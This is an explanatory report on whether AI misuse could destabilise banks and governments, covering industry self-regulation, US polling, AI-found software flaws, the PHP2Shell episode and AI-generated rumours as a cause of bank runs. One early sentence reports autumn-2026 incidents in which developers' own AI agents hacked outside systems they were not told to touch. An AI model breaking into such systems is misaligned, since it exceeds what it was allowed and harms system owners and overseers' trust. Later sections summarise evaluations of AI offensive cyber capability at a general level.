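# AI misuse, economic and political stability, and whether industry can regulate itself

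## What is claimed, and what would have to be true

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to do harm. Discussion of it often joins the worry that misuse could destabilise whole economies and governments, as well as harm individuals, with the worry that the companies that build AI will not prevent this through rules they write for themselves. The most important companies here are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, the worry about companies is also a dispute over current policy. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Washington has made industry self-regulation its response to a run of AI safety failures.

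### Misuse and the harm it does

A fraudster who clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother for bail money is misusing AI. If a chatbot gives her the wrong dose of a medicine, that is an accident. A software agent that breaks into a computer nobody told it to touch is acting against its instructions, which is not misuse either. Much of the alarm in the autumn of 2026 was about this last kind of incident, in which developers' own models hacked outside systems. Those incidents bear on how far anyone should trust the developers, but they are weaker evidence about what criminals or hostile states can do. Job losses and a fall in AI share prices are economic risks, not misuse.

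Harm from misuse comes at three levels:

- **Loss**: someone is hurt or robbed. The grandmother's savings are gone.
- **Disruption**: a service or process stops. A supermarket chain's card terminals go dead for a day and shoppers abandon their trolleys.
- **Instability**: an economy or government can no longer do its basic work. Wages fail to arrive across a whole country for two weeks, and nobody can say when they will.

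Many losses do not by themselves make a system unstable. Card fraud costs banks and their customers billions every year, but the payment system keeps working. Harm usually has to spread to get from one level to the next. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one place spreads until a whole system, such as banking, fails.

### Who makes the rules

Self-regulation means that companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, individually or through an industry body. In the United States, for example, the film studios' trade association runs the ratings scheme, and no federal law requires films to carry a rating. Under co-regulation, industry helps to write or apply the rules, and a public authority can enforce them. In Britain, the industry-funded Advertising Standards Authority rules on complaints about television advertisements, and the state regulator Ofcom can punish broadcasters that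 ignore its rulings. Binding law does not depend on industry's cooperation. A hygiene inspector, for example, can close a restaurant kitchen even if the owner disagrees with the rule.

In its weak form, self-regulation means that a single company reviews its own products. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, give the example of Microsoft, where internal review boards look at high-capability models before deployment. A stronger version has an industry body with published standards and outside evaluation. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes between these two versions, and separates both from voluntary review, in which a developer only lets the government look at a model before release. BBB National Programs is itself a self-regulation body, so it has an interest in making the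 stronger version look respectable. The distinction still holds, and an argument against the weak version may not work against the strong one.

An AI developer that regulates itself usually places safeguards on the use of its models, such as refusals, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. It also publishes a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It may make a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. It may also hire an external auditor to check whether it does what it says.

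### Three claims in one

The combined worry contains three claims, and a person can accept one while doubting the others:

1. Misuse can cause instability, and not only loss.
2. AI companies, left to themselves, will not prevent enough of it.
3. Some other arrangement would do better.

The claim about instability is true only if AI gives attackers something they could not get as cheaply without it, and the resulting harm exceeds what the usual safeguards can contain. These safeguards include backups, deposit insurance, central bank lending, courts and recounts. Evidence that fraud is growing, however fast, does not show that both conditions hold.

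In the claim about companies, the word "enough" covers two different failings: a company may be unwilling to prevent misuse, or it may be unable to. If a criminal uses its model to empty a bank's accounts, most of the loss is an externality, meaning that it falls on other people, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. A company may be unable to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because it has published the trained parameters. Anyone can then run and alter the model without the developer's oversight, and there is no account to ban. A legal duty can push an unwilling company to act, but it does much less about a model that is already on thousands of hard drives. A law could still restrict the next release.

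The claim about alternatives compares them with self-regulation, so companies' failure to regulate themselves does not establish it. Public authorities can be slow, lack expertise, or suffer regulatory capture, in which they bend rules to favour the companies they ought to restrain.

Someone who is 70% confident in each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 34% confident in all three. But the case for outside rules does not need all three. Even if misuse never caused anything worse than loss and disruption, companies might still prevent too little of it, and a law might still do better. If the claim about instability is also true, waiting for the first case before acting is a much worse policy, because compensation can make up for a theft but cannot do much for a country whose banks have stopped paying.

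### Who holds what

People who publicly argue about AI and stability mostly defend different parts of this claim. The International Monetary Fund and other financial authorities warn of systemic risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. That is a view about instability, and it implies little about whether companies can regulate themselves.

Company heads have asked for rules for years. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. He proposed a new agency with the power to grant and revoke licences for the most capable models, along with safety standards and independent audits. He also named the manipulation of voters as a significant concern. Critics suspected regulatory capture, since licences are easier for a rich incumbent to obtain than for a newcomer.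 By the autumn of 2026, leaders of frontier developers were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

President Trump opposes a slowdown because he says it would give China an advantage. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes him as seeing "tremendous self-policing" among the companies, six of which had just signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Basu reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the commitments and called them only "a start".

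Critics reject self-policing for different reasons. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that so much faith in it was misplaced unless the companies' intentions matched the public's interest. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute that studies the internet, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Jia's doubt is about the companies, while Pascal also makes a claim about what would work better, which needs its own evidence.

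### What the public thinks

Polls can help us judge whether a regulatory arrangement will last, but not whether self-regulation works. Sargent and colleagues argue that even well-designed oversight may meet resistance if the public distrusts the institution behind it.

The survey question closest to self-regulation comes from *National AI Toplines* (2025), an online panel survey of 2,257 likely US voters conducted in November 2025 for the advocacy group Demand Progress. Given two statements to choose between, 86% said developers of advanced AI should be "required to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models", while 7% preferred to let developers "determine for themselves whether their models are safe enough". In the same survey, 70% distrusted the companies to prioritise safety adequately, and 12% trusted them. An advocacy group's wording deserves suspicion, but a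 general preference for regulation does not explain the result. Respondents divided almost evenly on the regulation of business in general, with 45% fearing too much and 44% too little, whereas on AI 21% feared too much and 68% too little.

Minimum standards are also easy to favour when a question mentions no drawbacks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentioned one, asking US adults about independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". Support was again 86%, with 9% opposed. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) had already found that 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

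*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that seems to point the other way. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% of 1,001 registered voters chose the technology industry, more than chose state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%). But the industry leads only because the poll splits government into three options, which together drew 61%. The industry's 28% is still higher than the 7% that Demand Progress found three weeks earlier, most likely because "overseeing" a technology sounds much milder than deciding alone whether one's own product is safe.

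When surveys offer an option other than politicians or companies, many people choose it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let respondents pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts got 48%, a new federal agency 33% and AI companies 21%. Sargent and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 "who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among those who did name an institution, more than half wanted a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. In Britain, CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers in a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank.

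Surveys find that many Americans distrust both companies and the government on AI. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Republicans doubted the government more than Democrats did in 2024, by 70% to 54%, but Democrats doubted it more in 2026, by 74% to 61%, so the answers probably reflect who holds the White House as much as any view about AI. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (Verasight, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults, in which 49% said the government should have the final say in a safety dispute and 15% said the companies should. But when asked whether the government or Anthropic could better judge a model's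 safety, only 30% picked the government and 14% Anthropic, while more than half picked neither. Asked about the rules that companies propose, 43% thought they were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were a genuine attempt to protect the public.

It is unclear how much any of this affects how people vote. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues people said they cared about in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. That may be changing. Navigator Research found that the share of respondents placing AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026.

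### Evidence for something that has not happened

No economy or government has yet failed because someone misused AI, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Capable chatbots have been publicly available for about four years. By a statistical rule of thumb, *n* years without an event are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 3/*n* a year. For four years that is 0.75, or three events every four years. The rule also applies only if conditions stay constant, and the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022.

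The claim about instability has to rest on indirect evidence, and the most demanding kind is a complete causal chain. Suppose an attacker gets a model to help despite its safeguards. With its help, the attacker finds a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker has a fix, in a program that many banks share. The attacker breaks into several banks and corrupts their records faster than staff can restore them. Depositors then panic, and the central bank fails to calm them. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had (an invented, illustrative figure), the whole chain would have a chance of about 3%. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 27%. Real attempts are not independent, since a repair after the first may stop the other nine, and one success could affect many banks because they share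 the flaw. Writing the chain out is useful mainly because it shows which steps have evidence behind them and which rest on assumption.

Experiments can test single steps. Researchers give the same task to two comparable groups, only one of which has the AI model, and the difference in results is an estimate of what the model adds. This works well for the early, technical steps but badly for late ones such as a bank run, which researchers can't reproduce in a laboratory.

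Near misses cover more of the chain but are harder to interpret, since each shows both that a path was open and that something blocked it. In 2016, thieves with access to the systems of Bangladesh's central bank requested transfers of nearly $1 billion, without any help from AI. They got away with only $81 million, partly because a misspelt name made another bank query a payment. A barrier built for the purpose will probably hold again, but the spelling mistake was luck, and a language model would have corrected it.

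Records from comparable cases, such as earlier bank runs, blackouts and disputed elections, show how often trouble spreads and what usually stops it. But someone has to choose which cases to compare, and cases from before AI can't show its effects. The claims about companies and about alternatives depend less on such reasoning. They can be checked against a record, because companies have published promises with dates on them, other industries have tried to regulate themselves, and some governments already have AI laws in force.

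## Tracing a cyberattack to a financial crisis

The route from misuse to instability that financial authorities have described in most detail begins with a software flaw and ends with a run on the banks. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues traced it in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026), a June note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, followed in July with *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

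Both documents describe much the same chain of events. An attacker finds a flaw, turns it into a working attack and uses it on software that many banks share. Payments stop. Banks run short of cash and sell assets in haste, which pushes prices down, and at some point depositors and investors lose confidence. Adrian and colleagues worry that AI makes existing kinds of attack faster, more frequent and more likely to hit many institutions at once, but they don't think it adds a fundamentally new kind. Neither document gives a probability for the whole chain. AI mostly changes the first three steps. The later ones look like any other banking crisis, and central banks have long had tools for those.

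### Finding a flaw

Serious flaws in commercial software used to be found rarely, because few specialists could look for them and the search took a long time. The ESRB points out that banks built their routines around the rarity of these discoveries, ranking known flaws by danger and dealing with the worst first. Much of the evidence that AI has made such discoveries common comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners.

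Adrian and colleagues collect Anthropic's own figures on the model. In internal tests, it found thousands of severe zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. On a test that required working attacks on Firefox, the model scored 84%, against 15.2% for the previous best. It also scored 100% on Cybench, a standard set of cybersecurity tasks, so researchers can no longer use Cybench to compare the best models.

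These are a vendor's numbers about its own product, and outsiders could check few of them. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, matched only 126 entries in the public register of software flaws to the 23,019 findings that Anthropic had reported. Part of that gap is innocent, since researchers customarily keep a flaw secret until its maker has had time to fix it. But Garrity also counted more than 150 findings that had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline without publication. (VulnCheck is a vendor too. It sells information about which flaws matter.)

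Better evidence comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests. AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the runner-up, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In a separate set of short expert-level puzzles, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could solve any puzzle at that level.

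Three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A month later a newer version of the model finished the same test in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, but the difference between three and six could be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the longer trend, in which models from late 2025 completed 34% of the test on average and Mythos Preview completed 69%, according to the ESRB. The newer version also solved a second simulation in three of ten attempts. This simulation imitates an industrial control system, and no model had solved it before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

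A more serious limit is that the simulated network had no defenders, little of the defensive software that real companies run, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but AISI could not say whether the same held for well-defended ones. Large banks and payment systems try hard to be well defended, so the result is better evidence about a small lender, or a supplier with careless IT security, than about the core of the financial system. But Mythos Preview is now eight months old, and current models would probably score at least as high.

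The chain of events stops here if someone honest finds the flaw before an attacker does and the maker repairs it. AI makes this easier too.

### Turning it into an attack

Defenders have relied on the delay between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. Researchers who find a severe flaw customarily give the maker up to 90 days to fix it before telling the public. Attackers have then usually needed more time to build a working attack on a real target. The ESRB judges that AI can cut the gap between the first attack and widespread automated attacks from weeks to hours. One reason is that a published fix reveals where the flaw was, so banks have to install it before attackers can study it and exploit the flaw.

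Banks can't win that race just by installing every update at once. Regulators expect them to test changes first, because a hasty update can itself stop a bank from working. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, with no attacker involved. The ESRB cites estimates that this cost the 500 largest US companies alone more than $5 billion. If AI forces banks to patch faster, their own updates will cause some outages.

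Measurements of actual attacks suggest a less dramatic change than "weeks to hours". Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack on it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication barely changed, at about 200, compared with 194 and 196 in the two previous years. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat analysts found a steeper rise. They counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was about two-thirds higher.

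The median may mislead a bank, which has to be ready for the fastest attacker, not just the typical one. In one case in Google's data, an AI agent working for security researchers found a flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days after it was announced, and five more groups within seven days, some of which stole data.

If the attack works, the bank can still limit the damage by dividing its network so that a break-in on one machine doesn't open the rest. Staff have less time to step in than they used to. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others, down 65% in a year. This figure also comes from a vendor, and it covers all intruders, whether or not they used AI.

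### One component, many banks

A successful attack on one bank causes a loss or, at worst, a disruption. It threatens the financial system only if many banks fail together, and the chance of that depends far more on what the banks share than on how safe each one is.

Suppose a country has 20 banks, and each has a 1% chance of a crippling cyber failure in a given year (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail in the same year is about 1.4 in a million. But if all 20 rely on one component that has a 1% chance of failing each year and takes every bank down with it, the chance that all 20 fail together is 1 in 100.

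| Case | At least one bank fails | Five or more fail together | Average failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent banks, 1% risk each | 18% | 0.00014% | 0.2 |
| One shared component, 1% risk | 1% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Shared component, but each bank has a 90% chance of containing the damage | 0.9% | 0.04% | 0.02 |

The average number of failures is the same in the first two cases, so a supervisor who inspected the banks one at a time would see no difference between them. In the third case, containment cuts the risk of five or more banks failing together from 1% to 0.04%. That is still about 300 times the risk for independent banks, even though each bank is ten times safer than an independent one.

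Real banks are somewhere in between, running different software for some purposes but sharing operating systems, open-source code and a handful of cloud companies. AI raises the chance that an attacker finds a weakness in one of these shared parts and uses it against many banks before they can react. AI services may also become another shared part, because banks increasingly depend on the same few providers.

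Two things currently work against this, according to the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026). The most capable models were not widely available, and much of finance runs on closed, specialised software that is harder to attack than open-source code. The IMF expected both advantages to erode quickly. Adrian and colleagues also note that makers of custom financial software, on which poorer countries rely more heavily, often take longer to repair it.

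Authorities can also find out which technology financial firms share. EU law now makes most of these firms keep a register of their technology suppliers, though the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns that these registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers. Banks left to themselves will probably spend too little on containing attacks, since much of the benefit goes to other banks.

### From stopped payments to a run

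From here on the evidence about AI is thin, and the argument rests mostly on what economists know about financial crises in general.

An attack does the most damage if it reaches the systems that settle payments and securities trades between banks, because there are few substitutes for them. Adrian and colleagues at the IMF cite two failures that disrupted core markets, a technical problem at the Bank of England's main payment system in 2023 and a February 2025 outage of TARGET, which banks in the euro area use to settle large payments. Neither was an attack, and the systems recovered without a financial crisis following. That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may still be inside when engineers switch the system on again, or may have tampered with the records they need to restore.

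A payment stoppage causes a cash shortage because banks fund their payments with money they expect to receive the same day. A bank might start the morning with €1 billion in its account at the central bank, owe €10 billion to others and expect €10 billion from them. On a normal day, the incoming payments cover what it owes. If they fail to arrive while its own debts still fall due, the bank is €9 billion short by evening, although it has lost nothing. The established remedy is for the central bank to lend it the €9 billion against collateral or keep settlement open for longer. But the central bank needs working systems of its own to move the money, and reliable records of what the bank owns. Adrian and colleagues therefore want central banks to plan for cyberattacks when they prepare to provide cash in a crisis.

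If nobody lends the bank enough, it has to sell assets quickly, and so do others in the same position. Suppose another bank has €100 billion in assets and €5 billion in capital, which absorbs losses. If forced selling lowers the value of its assets by 2%, it loses €2 billion, or 40% of its capital, which gives it a reason to sell too. Central banks can interrupt this spiral by lending against the assets or buying them. AI matters here mainly because of its speed. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, argues that AI is moving trading and credit decisions towards real time, which would leave officials less time to act.

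The last step, a loss of confidence, is the hardest to predict. The ESRB worries that repeated outages, even short ones, could lead people to believe that the system is fragile and their money is safer elsewhere. Deposit insurance exists to prevent this. It works well for savers who fear their bank will fail, but probably less well for people who can't access their money and need to buy food.

The harshest of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios gives an idea of how much has to go wrong for a cyberattack to cause a financial crisis. A hostile state obtains a frontier model that looks likely to leak within months. Intelligence services expect the state to attack the arms industry, power and water, but it quietly breaks into the systems that settle payments and securities in the EU. The systems' operators detect some attempts but miss the more sophisticated ones. They have no comparable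 models and no common way to share warnings. When the state fears it can no longer hide its use of the model, it strikes early, floods the public with false information and leaks the model so that criminals and activist hackers join in. The backup arrangements can't cope, and the damage is systemic.

The ESRB attaches no likelihood to any of its scenarios and offers them as material for discussion, so this one is not a forecast. It is most useful as a list of conditions, several of which authorities can change in advance, such as the lack of a method for sharing warnings. Criminals who want to get rich need a payment system that works, so an attack like this requires someone who wants the damage for its own sake. A state whose own banks trade with Europe's would also suffer some of the damage. Some potential attackers remain, but they are fewer than the hackers capable of such an attack.

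### The record up to December 2026

The first link has changed. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset drawn from the public register, contains about 109,300 flaws published in 2026 up to 5 December, compared with about 47,800 in all of 2025. Serious flaws have increased too. The register gained about 8,000 flaws of high or critical severity in November 2026, or some 270 a day, compared with about 1,250 in November 2025. A bank that assesses each serious flaw individually, as the ESRB describes, therefore has more than six times as many to assess as a year earlier.

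*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that some of it comes from record-keeping, because GitHub and VulnCheck itself had expanded their cataloguing and entered old flaws retroactively. The count rose faster than that June headline forecast, passing 100,000 by mid-November.

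Attackers have used only a small part of this supply. Garrity counted 495 flaws that were first attacked in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI's help, so AI-found flaws don't seem more dangerous than others. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck still put the overall share at about 1.4% in November.

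The 1.4% is less reassuring than people often take it to be. The scoreboard Zero Day Clock does not divide the two counts, because the number of published flaws grew partly through wider permission to register them, which has nothing to do with attacks. Attacks also come to light late, sometimes years after a flaw is published. If the share holds steady while the total doubles, the number of attacked flaws doubles too, and 1.4% of 109,300 is about 1,500. Most importantly, the share describes the average flaw, but the chain to a financial crisis needs only one flaw in the right place.

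The year's best test of a flaw in a shared component came in October and involved PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, reports that researchers had noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but its maintainers left them alone because nobody could see a way to use them. In 2026 a security team called Calif, with some help from AI, found a way and told the foundation that maintains PHP. The resulting pair of critical flaws is known as PHP2Shell. This is a worrying precedent for the second link, because every large organisation has a backlog of bugs that it once judged harmless.

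Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, says the flaws set off mass patching worldwide. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed. A few days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported confirmed exploitation but still no mass attack. By early December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

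Some of what prevented a disaster can be repeated. The researchers told the maintainers before going public, and administrators patched quickly. But Germany's cybersecurity agency also found these two flaws more complicated to exploit than expected. Other flaws may be easier to exploit, and better models remove this kind of obstacle. PHP is also mostly website software, so a break-in could take down a bank's customer pages but would not by itself reach its ledgers or the settlement systems.

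Even so, the episode affected finance. Constantin reported that Japan's banks went offline, presumably as a precaution, since officials there knew of no successful break-in at the time. On the scale used here, that is disruption. Cyberattacks routinely cause losses, as the BeyondTrust thefts show, but they have not yet gone beyond disruption to cause instability. The World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) quoted the IMF as saying that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic", and this is still true at the end of 2026. It is much harder to say how much of the harm is due to AI misuse in particular. Investigators can see that someone attacked a flaw, but often not whether a model helped, and in the PHP and BeyondTrust cases the people known to have used AI were defenders.

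Those defenders are the main reason to doubt that the first link will keep getting worse. Help Net Security reported that Mozilla's engineers used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release of Firefox, so attackers can't use those bugs against anyone who has installed it. Garrity thinks that access to frontier models already favours defenders. The ESRB agrees that it will in the long run, but expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term because they don't need to test their changes or keep a bank running. The disagreement is partly about who is defending. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days, while a bank on old software may wait months for its supplier to provide one. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when the attacks on it began. In July the ESRB also reported that European institutions had lost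 access to Anthropic's latest models because of US export controls.

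## Estimating what false rumours, fraud and trading programs can do to banks and markets

An invented story about a healthy bank could also start a bank run without a cyberattack, and AI makes such stories cheap to write, illustrate and spread. AI might also help people to move share prices with false news, or to steal from so many victims that the harm extends beyond the stolen money. Researchers and officials have estimated these risks, and the most alarming estimate depends heavily on one assumption.

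### Why a run can ruin a solvent bank

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. Suppose a British bank has £10 billion in cash and £90 billion in loans, and owes its depositors £92 billion. It is solvent, with £8 billion of capital. A false rumour then frightens customers into withdrawing £42 billion. The bank pays the first £10 billion in cash and raises the other £32 billion by selling loans. Buyers who know it is in a hurry offer only 80p in the pound, so it has to sell loans worth £40 billion, and the £8 billion loss uses up all its capital. If customers withdraw any more, it can't repay everyone. A customer who expects more than about 46% of deposits to be withdrawn therefore has good reason to withdraw hers, even if she knows the rumour is false.

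Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report from the ESRB's scientific advisers, that deposit insurance normally makes people indifferent to the health of their bank. But if something alarms them, they rush to whatever they believe is safe.

History suggests that false alarms rarely destroy sound banks. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual US banks between 1863 and 1934. A run raised a bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points, but the risk depended on the bank's health. Runs ended in failure 59% of the time at the weakest tenth of banks and seldom at the strongest tenth. The researchers also identified 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion, the closest historical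 match to an AI-generated rumour. Only 11% of these runs (about six) ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent.

Strong banks survived runs by paying depositors, borrowing from other banks or finding an owner willing to put in more money. Some invoked rules that let them demand 30 or 60 days' notice for withdrawals, according to Liberty Street Economics' *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026).

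Two things weaken this evidence a little. Reporters may have been readier to call a rumour false when the bank survived it, which would make false rumours look more harmless than they were. Customers can also now move their money by phone in seconds, whereas a banker in 1907 had time to send for cash as the queue formed. On the other hand, nearly all of these runs happened before federal deposit insurance existed.

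### The £10 bank run

In February 2025 the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published the best-known estimate of how AI-generated rumours could affect banks. They showed 500 UK residents AI-generated stories and posts about unsafe banks. Afterwards 33.6% said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and 27.2% said "somewhat likely". Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports their main estimate that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million of deposits.

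Tech Monitor gives enough of the workings to rebuild the estimate:

1. An attacker shows 1,000 adverts.
2. At least 405 people move their money. The figure of 405 fits an assumption that 80% of the "extremely likely" group and 50% of the "somewhat likely" group do what they said (0.8 × 33.6% + 0.5 × 27.2% = 40.5%).
3. Each moves the average UK balance of £8,267, for a total of about £3.3 million.
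4. Some people share the story, which raises the total to £10.7 million. That is equivalent to nearly 1,300 people moving their money, or more than the number of adverts.

The weak point in this estimate is the 40.5%, because using it means treating someone who scrolls past an advert as if they had read the story at a researcher's request, believed it and then mostly acted on it. The price is realistic. For £10 to move £1 million, it has to buy about 300 views if nobody shares the story, or about 93 if sharing works as the researchers assumed, and advertisers often pay less than £10 for that many views. The poll was also large enough, since 500 people give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

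| Share of viewers who move their money | Moved per 1,000 adverts | Moved per £10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40.5% (the researchers' figure) | £3.3 million | £1 million |
| 10% | £830,000 | £250,000 |
| 1% | £83,000 | £25,000 |
| 0.1% | £8,300 | £2,500 |

(The table leaves out sharing and assumes that £10 buys 300 views.)

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. For an unsolicited advert about a bank that is visibly still open, 1% seems high, though even 0.1% would give the attacker a good return on £10. The amount moved per £10 is a poor measure of the danger, because a bank has a limited number of customers. If 1% of those who see the story move their money, then showing it to every customer moves about 1% of deposits, however much the attacker spends. The invented bank above fails when it loses 46% of deposits. Withdrawals would reach that level only if they frightened other customers into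 withdrawing, which a poll of individuals can't measure. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a Stanford working paper, simulates this effect by exposing artificial depositors to a viral panic post and passing their withdrawals through a network. The simulation helps to compare a bank's possible replies to a rumour, but it is weak evidence about what real customers would do.

The UK's deposit insurance also covers the people in this estimate, up to £120,000 per person at each bank, which is over 14 times the average balance. Money that people move usually goes to another British bank, which leaves the first bank short of cash but doesn't change total deposits in the banking system.

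The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classes the study as a hazard rather than an incident because no bank run took place. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the online bank Revolut, told Reuters that such an event was unlikely but possible, which seems about right.

### What happened at Silicon Valley Bank

The usual reply is that a run fuelled by social media has already destroyed a large bank. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. The two sums came to about 85% of its deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The review compares this with Washington Mutual, which lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. SVB's customers withdrew roughly 35 times as much per day.

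But the bad news about SVB was true, and it was a weak bank in the terms Correia and colleagues use. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. The day before the run, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of them at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise $2.25 billion in capital. It had also repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a cash shortage.

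SVB's depositors were also very different from the people in the British poll. US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000, and 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC releases study of 2023 bank failures* (2026). Banking Dive reports that the bank's "top depositors" each held $49 million or more. Fewer than 900 customers with balances that size could have withdrawn the whole $42 billion, compared with about four million customers with the average balance from the British estimate.

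The US deposit insurer, the FDIC (2026), later studied day-by-day transactions at SVB and two other banks that failed that spring, Signature Bank and First Republic. Fully insured retail customers generally did not run. Customers with a lot of uninsured money were far more likely to run, and the very largest depositors were the most likely. This is the best evidence against the £10 estimate because it records what people did with their money during the fastest runs in US history.

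Insurance is not a complete defence, though. The US government guaranteed every deposit at SVB and Signature after they failed, but Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank* reports that money kept leaving both banks. A business that will soon have to pay its staff may not want to rely on a guarantee. The trouble also spread, and *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) cites payments data showing that a small number of large depositors drove run-like outflows at 22 banks that month.

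Social media probably made the run worse. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) found that the third of banks that Twitter users had discussed most before the run lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. Neither bond losses nor uninsured deposits explained the gap. They describe social media as amplifying weaknesses in a bank's balance sheet, so it had the most effect on banks that were already weak.

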